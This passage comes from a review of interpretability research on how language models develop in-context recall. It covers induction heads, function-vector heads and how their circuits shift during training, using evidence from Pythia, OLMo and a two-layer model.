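The model still needed the context, since it did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the list. It had memorized which label belonged to X, and it found that label in the context and copied it, whichever character the label was paired with. The paper calls this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the model gradually came to rely more on memory.

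The second-layer heads, which had served as induction heads, hardly changed during the shift. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved almost as before, except those from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer, the shift stopped.

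This sharing also helped recall develop. On data that only recall could solve, the model plateaued for a long time, but it learned quickly if given the second layer from a model that had finished ordinary training. Even second layers trained only for the memory strategy worked if taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Earlier ones weren't developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

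A small mathematical model captures the competition and the cooperation:

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are vectors the model must learn, the starred versions are their correct values, and adjacent vectors are combined by a tensor product. Recall and the memory strategy both need $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer, so progress on one helps the other. Recall also needs $a$, while the memory strategy also needs $d$. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, which compete for the first layer. In the simulation, $d$ has eight times as many entries as $a$ and takes longer to learn, so recall appears first. But if $\mu$ is above zero, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero, so it eventually replaces recall.

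If $\mu$ is zero, recall is just as good in the long run and should last. The test of this used exactly the same image for the character in the list and the one to be labeled, instead of two drawings from the same class. Recall then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation, without competing circuits, for why some models generalize before they memorize. A model trained on a limited set of tasks first learns a simplified form of the memorized solution, which is close to the general one. The model then becomes less general as it fits the training tasks more exactly. However, Singh and colleagues' evidence that the first layer changed roles is more informative about their own model.

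### Does recall fade in language models?

Recall shows little sign of fading in language models. Recall of word lists stayed stable in all eight Pythia models up to 300 billion tokens of training. The training text should also help preserve recall. It has a large vocabulary with many rare words, and names often have new associations in each document, so memorization can't replace recall. A repeated token also matches its earlier occurrence exactly, much like the identical images that made recall last. In the 2023 experiments, recall still faded when word vectors from Llama models replaced the characters, but the data kept the same artificial format of fixed labels, and the experiments did not test whole language models.

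Xu's results contain one possible exception. Pythia 1B and OLMoE seem to have become worse at recalling a single random pair from unrelated tokens. At 6 billion tokens, removing the early heads that later dropped out lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then. By the end of training, it was about 4%. OLMoE's accuracy similarly fell from at least 10.3% to about 5%.

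This is probably a different kind of fading, because the models can't have memorized answers to random pairs. They may have learned to treat a single repeated token in meaningless text as weak evidence that the next token will repeat too. A list of several repeated words gives much stronger evidence. Testing both kinds of input at the same checkpoints would show whether the models had lost some ability to recall or had become more selective about when to use it.

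### Some induction heads become function-vector heads

A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For instance, if a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", the head's output can help the model give the opposite of a new word. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over ordinary prompts for a task. They then inserted that average while the model read a prompt with shuffled answers:

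$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{average inserted}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

A high score means that the head's usual output helps the model do the task even when the examples are misleading.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores to the 2% with the highest function-vector scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

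Ablations can be misleading because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

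On the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. The results are therefore consistent with the evidence that induction heads help models use repeated text, but they count strongly against the idea that induction heads account for most few-shot learning in large, fully trained models. In the smallest model, the two types of head were about equally important.

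This division is less clear when individual heads are followed through training. In seven Pythia models, many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads may instead implement both mechanisms, with their induction scores falling because their attention is divided.

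Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so a head doesn't have to perform induction first. Function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot learning, which is hard to explain if the mechanism depends on combining the two roles. A more direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still develop.

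The ablations also don't show what supports few-shot learning early in training. Accuracy begins to improve when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads emerge. Induction heads could be important at first and matter less once function-vector heads develop. Repeating the ablations at early checkpoints would show whether this happens.

Xu's tests had no category for function-vector heads and may have mistaken some of them for sinks, since a head that is useful only when a prompt contains examples might look like a sink on random tokens. Both studies included Pythia 1B, so comparing their lists of heads for that model would be a simple check.

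### What does it mean to say that the circuit formed?

If the heads keep changing, a single formation date can refer to several different events. Xu's measurements give these dates, each the first tested checkpoint at which the condition held:

| Event | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one induction head | 2 billion tokens | 2 billion or earlier | 20 billion or earlier |
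| At least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion or earlier |
| About two-thirds of the final heads | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
| All the final heads | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |

The first two dates are the most useful for studying when the mechanism becomes available. The last two depend on when training ends. If OLMo's training had stopped earlier, its final set of heads and the date that set was complete would both have been different. So a late date for the last head in the final set doesn't mean that the model couldn't recall before then.

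This also matters for studies that choose a head in the finished model and trace its development back through training, as Li did with Pythia's previous-token head. If another head had filled the same role earlier, this method would give too late a date for when the role was first filled. This is probably not a serious problem for Li, because the head developed no later than the model's benefit from repeated text. The risk would be greater for a head that strengthened long after the model could recall.

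In other tasks too, a model's final circuit can differ from the one it used earlier in training. Dahiya and Blondin, as cited in *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), found this in Pythia models completing a sentence with the right name. Moving one mature attention head into an early checkpoint recovered 35–68% of the later improvement. The early model could therefore already use much of what that head would later provide, though it still relied on a different circuit.

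A recall circuit can change even when the model keeps using the same heads. This happened in Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, where the same second-layer heads switched to a different strategy. In Pythia's name task, different heads took over but the strategy stayed the same. To show that a recall circuit has lasted, researchers need to test at each checkpoint whether the model recalls new pairings, which heads this depends on, and how those heads work together.
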